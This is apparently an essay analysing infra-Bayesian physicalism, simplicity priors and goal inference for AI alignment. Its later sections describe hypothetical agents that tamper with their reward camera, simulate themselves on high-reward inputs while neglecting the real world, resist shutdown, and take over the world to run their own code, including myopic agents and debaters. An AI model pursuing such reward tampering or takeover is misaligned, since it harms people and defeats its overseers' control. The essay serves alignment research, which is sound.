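Suppose a physicalist hypothesis describes a room with the magic box, the camera and a computer that runs G. Each observation includes the reward, so the hypothesis predicts the reward that appears in the histories on which the universe runs G. When the agent holds a sheet marked 0.9 in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6, the computer runs G on a history that ends with 0.9. The universe runs G on that history because the robot would move differently if G returned a different action on it. Nothing in the room depends on what G would return on a history ending with 0.6.

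The hypothesis therefore makes the same prediction as the proximal model, although it contains no statement about reward. It also covers the other proximal models. If someone alters the signal on the wire, the same description of the room implies that G receives the altered number. A Cartesian agent needs separate hypotheses for the camera, the wire and the memory cell, each with its own length.

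The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 even with the sheet in place. This could happen if the laws of physics had an exception for this camera that let light from the box reach it through any obstacle. As with the towel, such an exception has to define the camera in terms of fields, which could take thousands of bits. The alternative is a law that the universe runs G on histories in which the reward equals the number on the box. This law has to contain G. It also gives one program a special place in nature, whereas *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes a physicalist agent as one that does not regard itself as inherently special. Kosoy and Appel note that their translation of a Cartesian environment into a physicalist hypothesis uses the agent's source code, and conclude that an intelligent physicalist agent, whose code is long, gives such worlds little prior weight.

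In the earlier example, the rule for the wire took 100 bits and the rule for the box took 120, so the proximal model led by 20 bits. If G takes 10,000 bits, the proximal prediction needs nothing beyond the physics of the room, while the distal law needs 10,000 + 120 = 10,120 bits more. Swapping the lengths of the two rules, so that the rule for the box takes 100 bits, reversed the Cartesian result, but here it only reduces the proximal lead to 10,100 bits.

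The distal law may need even more bits, because it must do more than add a run of G. Suppose the universe runs G on a reward of 0.6, as the law requires, while the computer in the room still runs it on 0.9. Under Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss, the best-off copy determines the result, so the agent still gains by holding up the sheet. To make tampering pointless, the law must also prevent the computer from running G on 0.9, even though ordinary physics would make it do so.

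Cohen's argument assumes that the agent has no large bias against the proximal model. A physicalist agent with this prior easily satisfies the assumption. If its goal is to maximize the number that G receives, it expects the sheet to work without needing to test it.

### A second camera

The 10,120-bit lead applies only to a distal hypothesis in which the reward follows the box whatever the agent does to the room. A simpler hypothesis is that the designers hid a second camera and the computer uses it whenever the two images disagree. This requires no new law, and in a world that already contains engineers and cameras, it might take only 15 more bits than the hypothesis of a single camera. That would make it about 33,000 times less probable, a difference that a few surprising rewards could overcome.

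The agent would then correctly expect the sheet to fail, but it would not treat the box as the source of its reward. It could look for the second camera and cover that too. On Hear This Idea, Cohen considered replacing the camera with economic data sent over the internet and said that it made no real difference, because some physical system still has to carry the number to the agent. Designers can make that system harder to tamper with, and a well-informed agent will believe that they have, but the prior adds nothing to the protection this engineering provides.

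### Whether G really comes free

The calculation assumes that a hypothesis about the room does not have to mention G. But something in the hypothesis must make the robot's movements depend on what G returns.

A general consistency rule might be enough. It would require that if running one program involves running another, their outputs agree. A program that calculates how the room develops has to calculate what the robot's computer does, which includes running G. The rule and the laws of physics would then link the robot's movements to G without containing G's text.

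If no such rule is available, the hypothesis may have to treat the computer as a black box, write out G and state which physical quantity supplies its input. That statement is in effect a bridge rule. The proximal version would take 10,000 + 100 bits and the distal version 10,000 + 120, so the difference is again 20 bits, and it changes sign if the two bridge rules swap lengths. Kosoy and Appel say that physicalist hypotheses incur no penalty for bridge rules, which presupposes something like the arrangement that takes fewer bits. They have not defined the simplicity prior that would settle this, so the size of the proximal version's lead remains open.

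Another possible worry is that the bits needed to specify a location have only moved into the description of the physical state. Kosoy and Appel accept that describing the state of the universe takes more bits than describing a bridge rule, but they see no special difficulty in learning that state. A physicalist hypothesis does not have to specify where G runs, so it avoids the kind of address that Hutter estimated at 111 bits for a person. It must still imply that the universe runs G at all, and G is one particular text out of a vast number.

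Suppose that 4,000 of G's bits reflect accidents, such as which of two equally good designs an engineer happened to choose. If these choices are random under the laws of physics, the universe runs exactly this program with a probability of about 2^−4,000. The proximal hypothesis then has as little influence on the agent's policy as if it were 4,000 bits longer. The distal law avoids this penalty because it already contains G. The proximal lead therefore falls from 10,120 bits to 6,120, and it would fall to 120 if all of G's bits were accidental. The penalty disappears if the universe is large enough for every version of the engineers' choices to occur somewhere.

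The worry is stronger for Cohen's chess agent, which has only seen chess boards. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits and physics takes 16,000, a Cartesian agent's distal model is at least 15,000 bits shorter than one that includes physics. For a physicalist agent, a world consisting only of a chess board contains no computer, so the hypothesis has to include G to explain who is playing, which brings it to 11,000 bits. The physical-world hypothesis takes 20,000 bits, 16,000 for the laws and 4,000 for the accidents in G. The chess hypothesis is still 9,000 bits shorter, so the physicalist prior reduces the bias towards the distal model but does not remove it.

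### A prior that already contains G

Kosoy and Appel suggest another prior, which measures description length relative to the agent's own source code. A hypothesis can then refer to G in a few bits, which would remove most of the penalty on the distal law. They expect this prior to make Cartesian and physicalist hypotheses roughly equivalent for selfish agents, and suggest using it to get Cartesian algorithms to reason like physicalists. The definition is circular, because the prior is part of the program that defines it, but they think quining can probably resolve this.

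If a reference to G takes 10 bits, the distal law takes 10 + 120 = 130 bits. When G contains no accidents, the proximal prediction still needs nothing extra, so its lead is 130 bits. When G contains 4,000 accidental bits, the proximal hypothesis no longer needs to treat them as random, because it can include the claim that the computer at the end of the wire contains G. This claim takes 10 bits for G and 100 bits for the wire rule, so the lead is 130 − 110 = 20 bits, the same as for a Cartesian agent.

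| Extra bits beyond the shared physics | Proximal | Distal | Proximal lead | Lead if the two rules swap lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian agent | 100 | 120 | 20 | −20 |
| Physicalist agent, no accidents in G | 0 | 10,120 | 10,120 | 10,100 |
| Physicalist agent, 4,000 accidental bits | 4,000 | 10,120 | 6,120 | 6,100 |
| Physicalist agent, link to G written out | 10,100 | 10,120 | 20 | −20 |
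| Prior relative to G, no accidents | 0 | 130 | 130 | 110 |
| Prior relative to G, 4,000 accidental bits | 110 | 130 | 20 | −20 |

The distal model does no better in any of these cases than under the Cartesian prior. Removing the bridge rule either favours the proximal model much more strongly or leaves the comparison roughly unchanged.

Measuring length relative to G also brings back the problem of the towel. The exception "run G on black images from now on" had negligible prior weight because its description had to contain G. If G has a 10-bit name, that description might take only 30 bits. A designer who uses this prior to weaken the proximal model therefore gives up much of the protection that motivated physicalism.

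The usual theory of description length does not determine which prior is right, because a language with a built-in name for G is a legitimate programming language. The interpreter between the two languages takes about 10,000 bits, which accounts for nearly the whole proximal lead in this example.

### Adding a prior over goals

An agent can believe that its reward depends on the camera and still want a high number on the box, if its loss function refers to the box. The published theory takes the loss function as given and has no prior over goals. Kosoy and Appel list uncertainty about the loss function as a direction for future research. To compare the prior weights of goals, we can add a simplicity prior that gives a loss function L a weight of about 2^−K(L). This prior could represent a design or training process that produces goals with short descriptions more often than goals with long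 ones.

A goal about the number G receives is very short. Kosoy and Appel let the loss function take the agent's source code as an input, so the formula can refer to G without containing it. The formula only has to find the reward in each observation and add these up, which might take 30 bits on top of the general definition of a selfish loss.

A goal about the number on the box needs a transition program T, an observation rule E and a definition of the number in terms of T's states. If these take 2,000, 300 and 50 bits, the total is 2,350 bits, so the signal-based goal is 2,320 bits shorter.

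The physicalist theory does without the map ν from each hypothesis's physical states to the things the agent values. If ν took 3,000 bits and defining the number took 50, the goal about the box would take 3,050 bits, and physicalism would narrow the gap from 3,020 bits to 2,320. If ν took only 1,000 bits, the gap would be 1,020 bits, and replacing ν with T and E would widen it. No result shows that T and E are usually shorter than ν. T has to calculate how a world with boxes changes, while ν only has to identify the box in a given physical state. A clearer advantage of physicalism is that designers can write T once without knowing the true laws of physics, whereas each new physics needs its own ν.

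Removing ν does not change the sign of the gap. Under Definition 3.2, a goal about unobserved states uses everything that a goal about the signal uses, plus T and E.

Some world-based goals have short descriptions. If a cell's next state in a grid world depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on, there are 2^18 possible sets of rules, so 18 bits are enough to pick out the Game of Life. A glider fits in a 3 × 3 square, so specifying it takes 9 more bits. The goal of making gliders may therefore take about as many bits to specify as the goal of getting high rewards. The box takes many bits to specify because it requires a theory of a much more complicated world.

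### When the gap closes or reverses

The sign can also change if the goal has to include the text of G. The signal-based goal then takes 10,030 bits. A world-based loss may need neither G nor an observation rule if its T does not take the agent's action as an input. In that case, the goal about the box takes 2,050 bits, almost 8,000 fewer than the signal-based goal.

| Goal refers to | G written out | G given | G given and contains T and E |
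|---|---|---|---|
| Number that G receives | 10,030 | 30 | 30 |
| Number on the box, using Definition 3.2 | 12,350 | 2,350 | 80 |
| Number on the box, without the agent | 2,050 | 2,050 | 65 |

Counting G towards complexity thus makes both the distal law and the signal-based goal less probable, which favours the signal for beliefs but the world for goals. The published definitions count G towards the complexity of hypotheses but give it to the loss function without adding to that function's complexity, so this prior favours the signal in both comparisons.

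Leaving G's description length out of a goal's complexity seems reasonable when the goal forms inside an agent, because a program can use its own input without containing a second copy of itself. It seems less reasonable when someone specifies the goal from outside. That person has to identify a particular program to ask for a high number in its input, but can ask for a high number on the box without describing the machine that will produce it.

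The last column of the table shows how much existing knowledge can help. If the designers have already put T and E into G, the goal can refer to each of them in perhaps 15 bits, and the gap falls from 2,320 bits to 50. A 50-bit gap is still a factor of about 10^15 in prior weight, but its size depends on what the agent's model makes easy to express. If the model has a 10-bit name for the number on the box, the two world-based goals take 40 and 25 bits, and the second is shorter than the signal-based goal.

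Pre-training could have the same effect if a model learns about boxes and cameras before its goal forms. But in the published theory the loss function is fixed from the start, so nothing the agent learns later can shorten it. The knowledge also has to include a program for how boxes behave. An agent that predicts the room using only quantum fields would still need all of T.

### Inferring the goal from a user

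Kosoy's proposal for aligning an AI has the AI work out what a particular person wants, so it doesn't need a prior over the AI's own goals. She first called it PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". Her article *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a later version, Physicalist Superimitation, which she has since renamed Computational Superimitation. The proposal is still informal.

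For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI uses the bridge transform to find out which programs are running, then decides which of them are agents. It identifies the user among these agents and infers the user's utility function. It discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the user's utility function inferred under each one. The AI does not value any reward register for its own sake.

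PreDCA looked for the user among the AI's precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented the AI's program from running. The later version looks for a tight causal loop, such as the one between an AI and a person in the same room who can observe each other's actions. The AI pursues the goals the user had before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing the user's values.

To infer a utility function, Kosoy starts from a measure of how well a policy π fits the pursuit of some goal:

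g₀(π) = max over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

The first term is the length of the shortest policy π′ whose expected utility under U is at least as high as that of the user's policy π. The second is the length of the goal. The utility functions with the highest scores are the candidates for what the user wants. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also gives a fuller measure, which infers the user's prior and subtracts the number of bits needed to describe it.

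The subtraction rules out contrived explanations. Suppose a person's policy takes 8,000 bits to describe, and U assigns the maximum value to behaving exactly like that person and zero to anything else. The policy is perfect under U, but U also takes about 8,000 bits to describe, so U scores about 0. A utility function that values everything equally is very short, but the shortest possible policy does equally well under it, so that function also scores about 0.

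A longer goal can score as well as a shorter one, because a policy that pursues it well may have to contain it. Suppose a competent general planner takes 5,000 bits, so that adding a 2,350-bit goal gives a policy of 7,350 bits. If no shorter policy does as well as the user, the score is 7,350 − 2,350 = 5,000. Under the same condition, a 30-bit goal also scores 5,030 − 30 = 5,000. The goal's length cancels whenever a policy must contain the whole goal to do as well as the user.

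With unlimited computing time, the planner can be very short, because it can search every possible plan. A commenter on the article argued that some highly capable agents would therefore get low scores. Kosoy agreed and said she regards this measure as a toy model. A more realistic one would also account for how much computation a policy needs.

### A user who cares about the world, and one who does not

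The measure is defined on the user's whole policy, including what the user would do in situations that never arise. If a user cares about the state of the world and would refuse to wear goggles that show a perfect one, that refusal counts as evidence even if nobody ever offers the goggles. This is an advantage over the example of the box and the camera, where an agent that only observes its rewards gets no evidence until something comes between the box and the camera.

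The refusal may still count for little, because the measure compares expected utilities, which depend on how probable the prior makes each situation. Suppose we could score both a 30-bit goal about the user's own inputs and a 2,350-bit goal about the world. If chances to wear goggles are common, a 200-bit policy of putting them on does better than the user by the input goal's standard, so that goal gets a low score. If such chances are rare, a planner that pursues pleasant inputs behaves almost exactly like the user. With minor improvements elsewhere, it could match the user even by the world goal's standard, at a length of, say, 5,050 bits.

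| | Goal about the user's inputs | Goal about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Goggles common | 200 − 30 = 170 | 7,350 − 2,350 = 5,000 |
| Goggles rare | 5,030 − 30 = 5,000 | 5,050 − 2,350 = 2,700 |

In the second case, the measure attributes the wrong goal to the user. An AI that acted on that goal would provide the goggles, although the user's policy is to refuse them. The mistake comes from the simplicity term, since the two goals explain the user's policy almost equally well.

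A related problem affects perfectly rational users. Kosoy conjectured that a perfect agent's policy would determine its utility function almost uniquely. A reader pointed out that if the agent never takes some action, the value of what would follow that action can change without affecting the agent's best policy. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might be true. For a user who always refuses the goggles, a utility function that assigns zero to every life with goggles has the same best policy as one that depends on the real world behind them.

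The inference is easier for a user who really cares only about their own inputs, because the goal is short and fits the user's acceptance of the goggles. The AI would then try to give the user the best possible stream of experiences, whatever happened outside. This counts as success by Kosoy's criterion, under which an AI is aligned if it optimizes the user's utility function with respect to the user's beliefs. The AI's own goal is still about the world in one sense, because it requires the universe to run the user's program on pleasant inputs. Changing the number in the AI's own reward register would do nothing to achieve that.

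The simpler Cartesian versions of the proposal could treat every user this way. The formula for g₀ covers only utility functions defined on a person's own actions and observations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a design in which the AI acts alongside the user and optimizes such a function. It acknowledges that the result is an experience machine, a device that supplies good experiences of events that aren't happening. In another design, the AI translates its own observations into the user's and applies the user's utility function to them. It might then seek the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves without benefiting the actual person.

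A goal about the world can be translated into one about observations by taking an average. Suppose the user wants a high number on the magic box and believes that its display is right 99% of the time, with an average of 0.5 on the box when the display is wrong. If the display shows 0.9, the expected number on the box is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.896. Let U be the actual number on the box and U′ the expected number given what the user sees. Averaged over everything the user might see, every policy available to the user has the same expected utility under U and U′, so the user's behavior can't distinguish the two goals.

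An AI that controls the display can distinguish them easily. Under U′ it would show a 1, which has a value of 0.995 whatever the box contains. If the measure covered both functions, the first term would be equal and only the lengths would differ. Defining U′ usually requires the definition of U plus a rule for averaging, so simplicity would slightly favour U, the goal about the world, but g₀ can represent only U′.

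Kosoy hopes that a theory of goals about unobserved things will solve this problem, and physicalist loss functions are one candidate. Her article leaves open whether the AI should model its user as a physicalist agent or a Cartesian one. A Cartesian model would give the user's inputs and outputs the special status that physicalism takes away from the AI's.

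## How an agent could obtain its goal by running simulations

A goal about a signal and a goal about the world can lead to similar behavior even if their prior weights are very different. A physicalist agent values computations wherever they run, so it might satisfy either goal by running a simulation in which the goal is met. Whether this works depends partly on the monotonicity principle, a restriction that Kosoy and Appel place on loss functions.

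### Why the loss can never rise

The restriction arises because the bridge transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't. The agent judges each policy by the worst case its beliefs allow. If it prefers that a program not run, the worst case is always that the program runs, so the preference can't guide its choices.

Proposition 3.1 in Kosoy and Appel's theory makes this exact. For any loss function L, let

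L_max(y, α) = max over α′ ⊆ α, with y in α′, of L(y, α′)

A smaller α means that the world settles more facts about computations, so L_max is the highest loss among α itself and all the cases in which more computations are running. According to the proposition, L and L_max have the same expected loss under any belief that allows every smaller α. The expected loss under L_max can't be lower, because L_max is never below L. It can't be higher either, because any contribution in the belief can be changed by moving its weight on each α to whichever α′ has the highest loss, where α′ is α or anything smaller. The belief also allows this new contribution, and its expected loss under L equals the original contribution's expected loss under L_max.

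An agent with the loss L thus behaves as if it had L_max, so Kosoy and Appel require loss functions to be monotone from the start. The fair counterfactual complicates the argument, because a smaller α can make the agent responsible on more histories. Kosoy and Appel do not work through that case.

Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, a red room and a green room. Ignoring cases in which the world settles only a relation between programs, the universe can run G in neither room, in one of them or in both, and the loss must satisfy

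L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both)

Suppose a designer ignores these inequalities and writes a loss for an agent that hates red rooms.

| Rooms in which G runs | Loss as written | L_max |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Adding a red room always increases the loss as written, but it makes no difference under L_max, because the agent has to allow for a red room it doesn't know about. Kosoy gave Filan the example that even a description of the universe in terms of quantum fields might leave out some smaller structure that encodes many suffering people.

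### Death, extra copies and bad worlds

For a selfish agent, no outcome can be worse than death, because death means that the universe runs G on no further histories. An extra copy of the agent can never increase its loss. For an agent that cares about the world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another world with no causal connection to this one can never do harm, however miserable its inhabitants are. Kosoy and Appel point out that the principle also makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

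People seem to have preferences that the principle forbids, since they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, roughly in order of plausibility. The first is that the principle binds only perfect physicalists, and people are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors did not need to be perfect physicalists, and people took many centuries to stop regarding the human mind as metaphysically special. If this response is right, a theory of human preferences might have to add something to a physicalist hypothesis, such as a rule for which of several copies a person will turn out to be.

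Another possibility is that the formalism is wrong. Kosoy and Appel knew of a simple repair that uses only the maximal points of the bridge transform. But with this repair, a more detailed hypothesis could overturn earlier conclusions, and they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

They also suggest that people who seem to prefer death to a bad life may not fully believe in death. An agent has never experienced its own death, so if it has an open-minded prior, it gives some probability to an afterlife. Suppose death without an afterlife has the worst possible loss, 1, and the agent gives a probability of 0.2 to an afterlife with a loss of 0.3. Death then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.86, so the agent would choose it over a life with a loss of 0.9. This does not explain why someone might wish that a miserable extra copy had never existed, because creating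 a copy doesn't involve anyone's death.

The last response is to accept the principle along with its odd consequences. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered its conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* argues that the problem has another source besides physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent plans as if a malevolent deity controlled whatever it is uncertain about. With some reasonable extra assumptions, this leads to the monotonicity principle even without physicalism. If that is right, fully fixing the problem would require changing more than the bridge transform.

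### A better life on a computer

Kosoy and Appel say an agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation. Under their selfish loss, the best-off copy determines the result. They do not apply this to reward seeking in their article, so the following example extends their definitions and uses invented numbers.

Suppose the agent's complete history has ten steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and its overall loss is the average. The first step has a loss of 1. In the real world the other nine steps have a total loss of 6, so the real history has a loss of 0.7. After the first step, the agent also sets up a computer to run G on a different continuation of its history, in which every observation includes the highest possible reward. The simulated continuation shares the bad first step but adds no further loss, so its loss is 0.1. Then

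L_phys = min(0.7, 0.1) = 0.1

A Cartesian agent gains nothing by running these simulations, because the simulated rewards never reach its own inputs. The physicalist agent does gain, and it also stops caring about the robot. If building the computer ruins the robot's remaining nine steps and raises the loss of the real history to 1, the agent's loss is still 0.1.

The simulation can be crude because the loss depends only on rewards. The computer can give G the same blank image and the highest reward at every step, but it must run G each time, since a stored list of high rewards would not count.

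The fair counterfactual does not rule this out. It disregards the fabricated record of a thousand lever pulls only because the universe never ran G on the earlier parts. If a simulation begins with the robot's real history and runs G one step at a time, the universe has run G on every earlier part, and G returned every action in the record. The other condition, that the agent's computer reports correctly, excludes only observations that misreport a calculation. The simulation could also begin at the start of the agent's life with a fabricated first observation, which would avoid the bad first step and reduce the loss to 0.

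The horizon counts steps in the agent's history, not physical time. The simulation can therefore run much faster than the robot, or start after the robot has broken down. It has to run for enough steps, though, because the formula assigns the worst possible outcome to any missing steps. After k simulated steps, the simulated history has a loss of (10 − k)/10, which falls below 0.7 only at the fourth step and reaches 0.1 at the ninth.

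The agent can't assume that such a simulation already exists somewhere. With a monotone loss, the worst case is the one in which the fewest computations run, so a simulation helps only to the extent that the agent's beliefs guarantee that it runs.

Kosoy has since described the same danger in several proposals for making AI safe. One is myopia, which means making an AI care only about the near future. Cohen and colleagues discuss it as a way to prevent an agent from interfering with its reward. A myopic physicalist agent would care mainly about runs of G on short histories, and a run in a thousand years would count as much as one today. Kosoy expects such an agent to take over the world and then run its code on whatever inputs it wants.

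Another proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue against each other. Only one can win, so if one AI's loss is L, the other's must be −L. If both are monotone, L can't depend on which computations run, so the two have nothing to compete over. Kosoy expects the debaters to take over the world together and then run each one's code on the input "I won the debate". An AI trained to forecast or to imitate people could likewise run itself on inputs that show it making perfect forecasts. She concludes that using physicalism to protect an AI from hypothetical simulators does more harm than good in most such proposals, unless the AI learns what its users value.

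### Does the agent have to guard its reward forever?

Cohen's agent has to keep guarding its reward for as long as it wants to receive any. But once a computer has run G on a complete history with the lowest possible loss, a physicalist agent could lose control of everything without increasing its loss. This is because later events can't change the fact that the universe ran that computation.

This could greatly shorten the struggle. If the horizon is a million years at one step per second, and the agent's computer can run a million steps per second, the simulation takes one year. Kosoy and Appel hope to extend the theory to infinite horizons. Simulating one need not take much longer if later steps count for less. For example, if each step counts 1% less than the one before, the steps after the first thousand make up only about 0.004% of the total weight.

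But people could switch the computer off during that year, so the agent has a reason to take control first, as Kosoy expects. It also can't be certain that a simulation worked. Suppose each run independently has a 1% chance of failing, perhaps because of a hardware fault. After three runs, the probability that all of them failed is one in a million, so a fourth would make success only slightly more likely.

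The agent would still want a fourth run, even if it ruined the robot's life. With three runs, the agent's expected loss is 0.1 plus 0.6 × 10^−6, because the real history's loss of 0.7 matters only if every run fails. If a fourth run raised the real history's loss to 1, the expected loss would fall to 0.1 plus 0.9 × 10^−8. The expected benefit of another run shrinks as the runs accumulate, but so does the expected harm, because both matter only if all the earlier runs failed.

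Finishing one computation is therefore enough only if the agent is certain that it succeeded. Otherwise, the agent can keep using resources for more runs, much as Cohen's agent keeps using them to protect its camera. If the simulating agent thought that any remaining failure had a cause shared by every run, such as an error in its copy of G, it would stop repeating the simulation but would have a reason to keep checking the copy.

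### Simulated diamonds

A physicalist agent can also achieve goals about the world by running simulations because, as Kosoy told Filan, it makes no distinction between a thing and a simulation of it. An agent that values diamonds can use the theory of physics that defines diamond to simulate a history containing diamonds, without turning any carbon into diamond.

The same is true of the magic box. Suppose an agent's goal is a high number on the box, and the real box displays 0.3, so the agent's loss is 0.7. The agent could reduce its loss to 0.1 by running G together with the transition program T on a simulated history in which the box displays 0.9. An agent that wants a high signal and one that wants a high number on the box might then both try to get a large computer and neglect the room.

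Under Definition 3.2, the world-based agent may not have to simulate itself. It can hold a sheet marked 0.9 in front of the camera and use a computer to run T on states in which the number on the box rises to 1 behind the sheet. If T lets nature choose such a rise, this history is admissible, because it matches the robot's actual observations and the universe has run T on its states. The agent's loss then falls as if the number on the real box had risen to 1. The designers made the goal depend on the box so that covering the camera would not help, but here the sheet allows the computed history to match the observations.

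The two goals still differ in what a simulation has to contain. The signal-based agent's simulation needs only G, blank images and high rewards. The world-based agent's simulation also needs T, which could require far more computation if T describes a whole society. If T includes the people whose well-being the box measures, the simulation contains people who are living well, and someone who accepts Kosoy's view of value should count that as good. If T treats the number on the box as something nature can set freely, the simulation contains a high number that doesn't measure anyone's well-being.

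This matters for an AI that adopts its user's goals. Kosoy and Appel consider a user who cares about the state of a grid like the one in the Game of Life, and an AI that minimizes the physicalist version of the user's loss. They expect the result to be close to optimal for the user in all probable scenarios. One exception they mention is an AI that creates several disconnected worlds, some of them bad. With two users, Alice and Bob, it might make a separate world for each, and Alice's might contain things Bob considers atrocities. Kosoy and Appel think an AI usually has no incentive to create disconnected worlds. But a simulation can serve as one, and running it may be easier than improving the world the user lives in. The AI could then neglect the user's world without increasing its loss.

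### Without the monotonicity principle

In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which develops a version of the theory that Kosoy had devised to remove the principle. A hypothesis is now a belief directly about pairs (y, α), without the physical states. It has to satisfy two conditions:

(1) y is always in α; and

(2) For every function s from Γ to Γ, if the hypothesis allows a contribution, it also allows the result of replacing y with s(y) in that contribution and deleting the cases in which s(y) is outside α.

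For example, if α leaves the value of 7×9 open, condition (2) requires the hypothesis to allow every value in α. The agent can be certain that the answer is 63 only if something in the world computes it. Ogren also proves that if one program runs only when another returns 0, the world must at least partly run the other program.

The conservative bridge transform brings physics into the framework. It applies every function s to the original transform's contributions with the largest sets α, deletes the contradictory cases, and then adds averages, limits and lowered versions of the results. This is close to the simple repair that Kosoy and Appel rejected in 2021, but applying the functions s ensures that the result satisfies the new conditions. The transform can produce every hypothesis of the new kind, and a weighted average of such hypotheses is also a hypothesis of that kind.

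The designer can now keep the loss for the agent that hates red rooms unchanged. An agent can also have the goal that a program representing a suffering person does not run. When it plans, it can use rough estimates to learn what it needs about that person without running a simulation detailed enough to involve the suffering.

The drawback, which Kosoy and Appel foresaw, is that narrowing a hypothesis can add possibilities the agent had previously excluded. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects a limit on learning, namely that an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that it is not. This limit restricts the guarantees anyone could prove. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining hole in the framework. Several proofs about quantum mechanics also rely on monotonicity, so researchers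 would have to revisit them.

The simulation route works because computations have value wherever they run and because the best-off copy determines the loss. It does not require monotonicity. In the new version, computations still have value wherever they run, but designers can choose other rules for combining copies. The next table applies three rules to the real history, which has a loss of 0.7, and simulated histories, which have a loss of 0.1 each.

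| Rule | No simulation | One simulation | 99 different simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.106 |
| Worst-off copy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Averaging gives the agent a reason to keep running simulations even if it is certain that every earlier one succeeded, because each new history lowers the average loss a little further. Identical runs count as one, but changing a single pixel makes a new history. With the worst-off rule, simulations bring no benefit and the agent has to improve its real history. However, a single run of G on a very bad history anywhere in the universe could then fix the agent's loss at the maximum and leave it with no reason to prefer one action over another.

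None of these rules can count only the real history, because a pair (y, α) does not record where a program runs. Kosoy and Appel suggest designing a loss that counts only copies in "baseline reality", but they have not written one. In a later sketch of how physicalist agents might learn, Kosoy ignores any direct effect on the loss from computations the agent runs on its built-in simulator. The agent would then have no reason to simulate itself there, but it could still build another computer in the world and simulate itself on that.

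Kosoy has also proposed "transcartesian" agents, whose hypotheses include a map from the physical state to the actions and observations of one particular user. The loss can depend only on those actions and observations and doesn't have to be monotone, so a simulation of the user on another computer doesn't affect the loss unless the map reads from it. But the map is a bridge rule for the user, and a longer description of it lowers the hypothesis's prior weight. The agent may therefore believe that the user is in a simulation, though Kosoy argues that the user would find that hypothesis equally compelling.

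## What the comparison assumes about the agent

Nobody has fully defined the simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses that produced the bit counts for the box and the camera. The counts also assume an agent that can learn and that has its own source code. Kosoy and Appel have not proved that a physicalist agent can learn, and a trained neural network does not start out with its own source code.

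### A prior without a definition

Kosoy and Appel list a physicalist counterpart of Solomonoff's prior among their open problems. Kosoy suggested to Filan that it could be built from programs with access to an oracle, an outside source of answers. For example, a program that computes the even-numbered bits of a sequence and gets the others from the oracle represents the set of all sequences with those even bits. The program's length determines the prior weight of the set as a whole.

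A physicalist hypothesis also has to link programs to physics, and Kosoy later sketched a way to do this. In her sketch, a machine M determines which assignments of outputs to programs belong to α, the set compatible with what the physical world settles. M has two oracles that answer queries about program outputs, one using the actual assignment y and the other using a rival assignment y′. M may exclude y′ from α only if the oracles have answered at least one of its queries differently. The actual assignment therefore always belongs to α, because when y′ is y itself, the oracles' answers are always the same. M can also read random bits and "ambiguous" bits, which supply ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty respectively.

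This rule affects whether a hypothesis about the room has to contain the agent's program, G. If M queries only the program that calculates how the room develops, an assignment that agrees with y about the room but disagrees about G stays in α, so the universe does not count as running G. M therefore has to query G as well. If M contains G's text in order to do this, the proximal model leads by only 20 bits in the earlier example, and swapping the lengths of the two rules reverses the lead.

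M might instead use a general procedure that finds the programs a physical system runs and checks each one. If that procedure were 1,000 bits long, the proximal lead would be about 10,120 − 1,000 = 9,120 bits. Kosoy's sketch allows both kinds of machine, but nobody has written the procedure, so its length is unknown.

Kosoy has also wondered whether a hypothesis needs physical states at all. Replacing the physical state with α and applying the bridge transform again does not change the result. A simplicity prior could therefore range directly over beliefs about y and α. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later adopted hypotheses of this form. Kosoy guessed that this prior would be about the same as one over hypotheses with physical states, though she thought physical states might still be needed to specify the right prior.

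One reason to expect the two priors to be close is that fixed programs can convert between their descriptions. One program can apply the bridge transform to a description with physical states and then discard the states. Another can turn a description without physical states into one that uses α as the state. If each program takes at most 300 bits, the length of any hypothesis differs by at most 300 bits between the two priors, and the difference in length between two hypotheses changes by at most 600. That is too little to reverse a lead of 9,120 bits, but it might reverse a lead of 20.

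### What a physicalist agent could learn

A lead in prior weight matters less if the agent is sure to learn the truth without losing much along the way. A regret bound gives this kind of guarantee by limiting how much worse the agent does, over a given period, than one that knew the truth from the start.

Kosoy's later account of learning does not ask the agent to find out which universe it is in. Physical experiments can be irreversible, and an agent cannot learn by trial and error which button destroys it. Experiments in mathematics are safer, because a computer can run a program and report the result. The agent in this account has three modules:

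- a simulator, which is a general-purpose computer that runs programs on request;
- a learner, which chooses the programs, studies the results and finally writes a program of its own;
- a controller, which runs the learner's program and handles all actions and observations in the outside world.

During training, the learner works only with the simulator and receives no outside observations. To plan for the magic box, it could simulate many rooms drawn from its prior over universes, try different policies in them, and give the controller the best policy it finds. It has to choose its samples at random because an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case. If its choices were predictable, the worst case would be programs that behave well on exactly the samples it checks and badly everywhere else.

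Kosoy then requires that the learner's average loss approach that of the best policy for someone who already knew the relevant mathematics. The allowance for mistakes depends on how complex the mathematical facts are and how long the programs that test them take to run. She has not proved that any algorithm meets this requirement.

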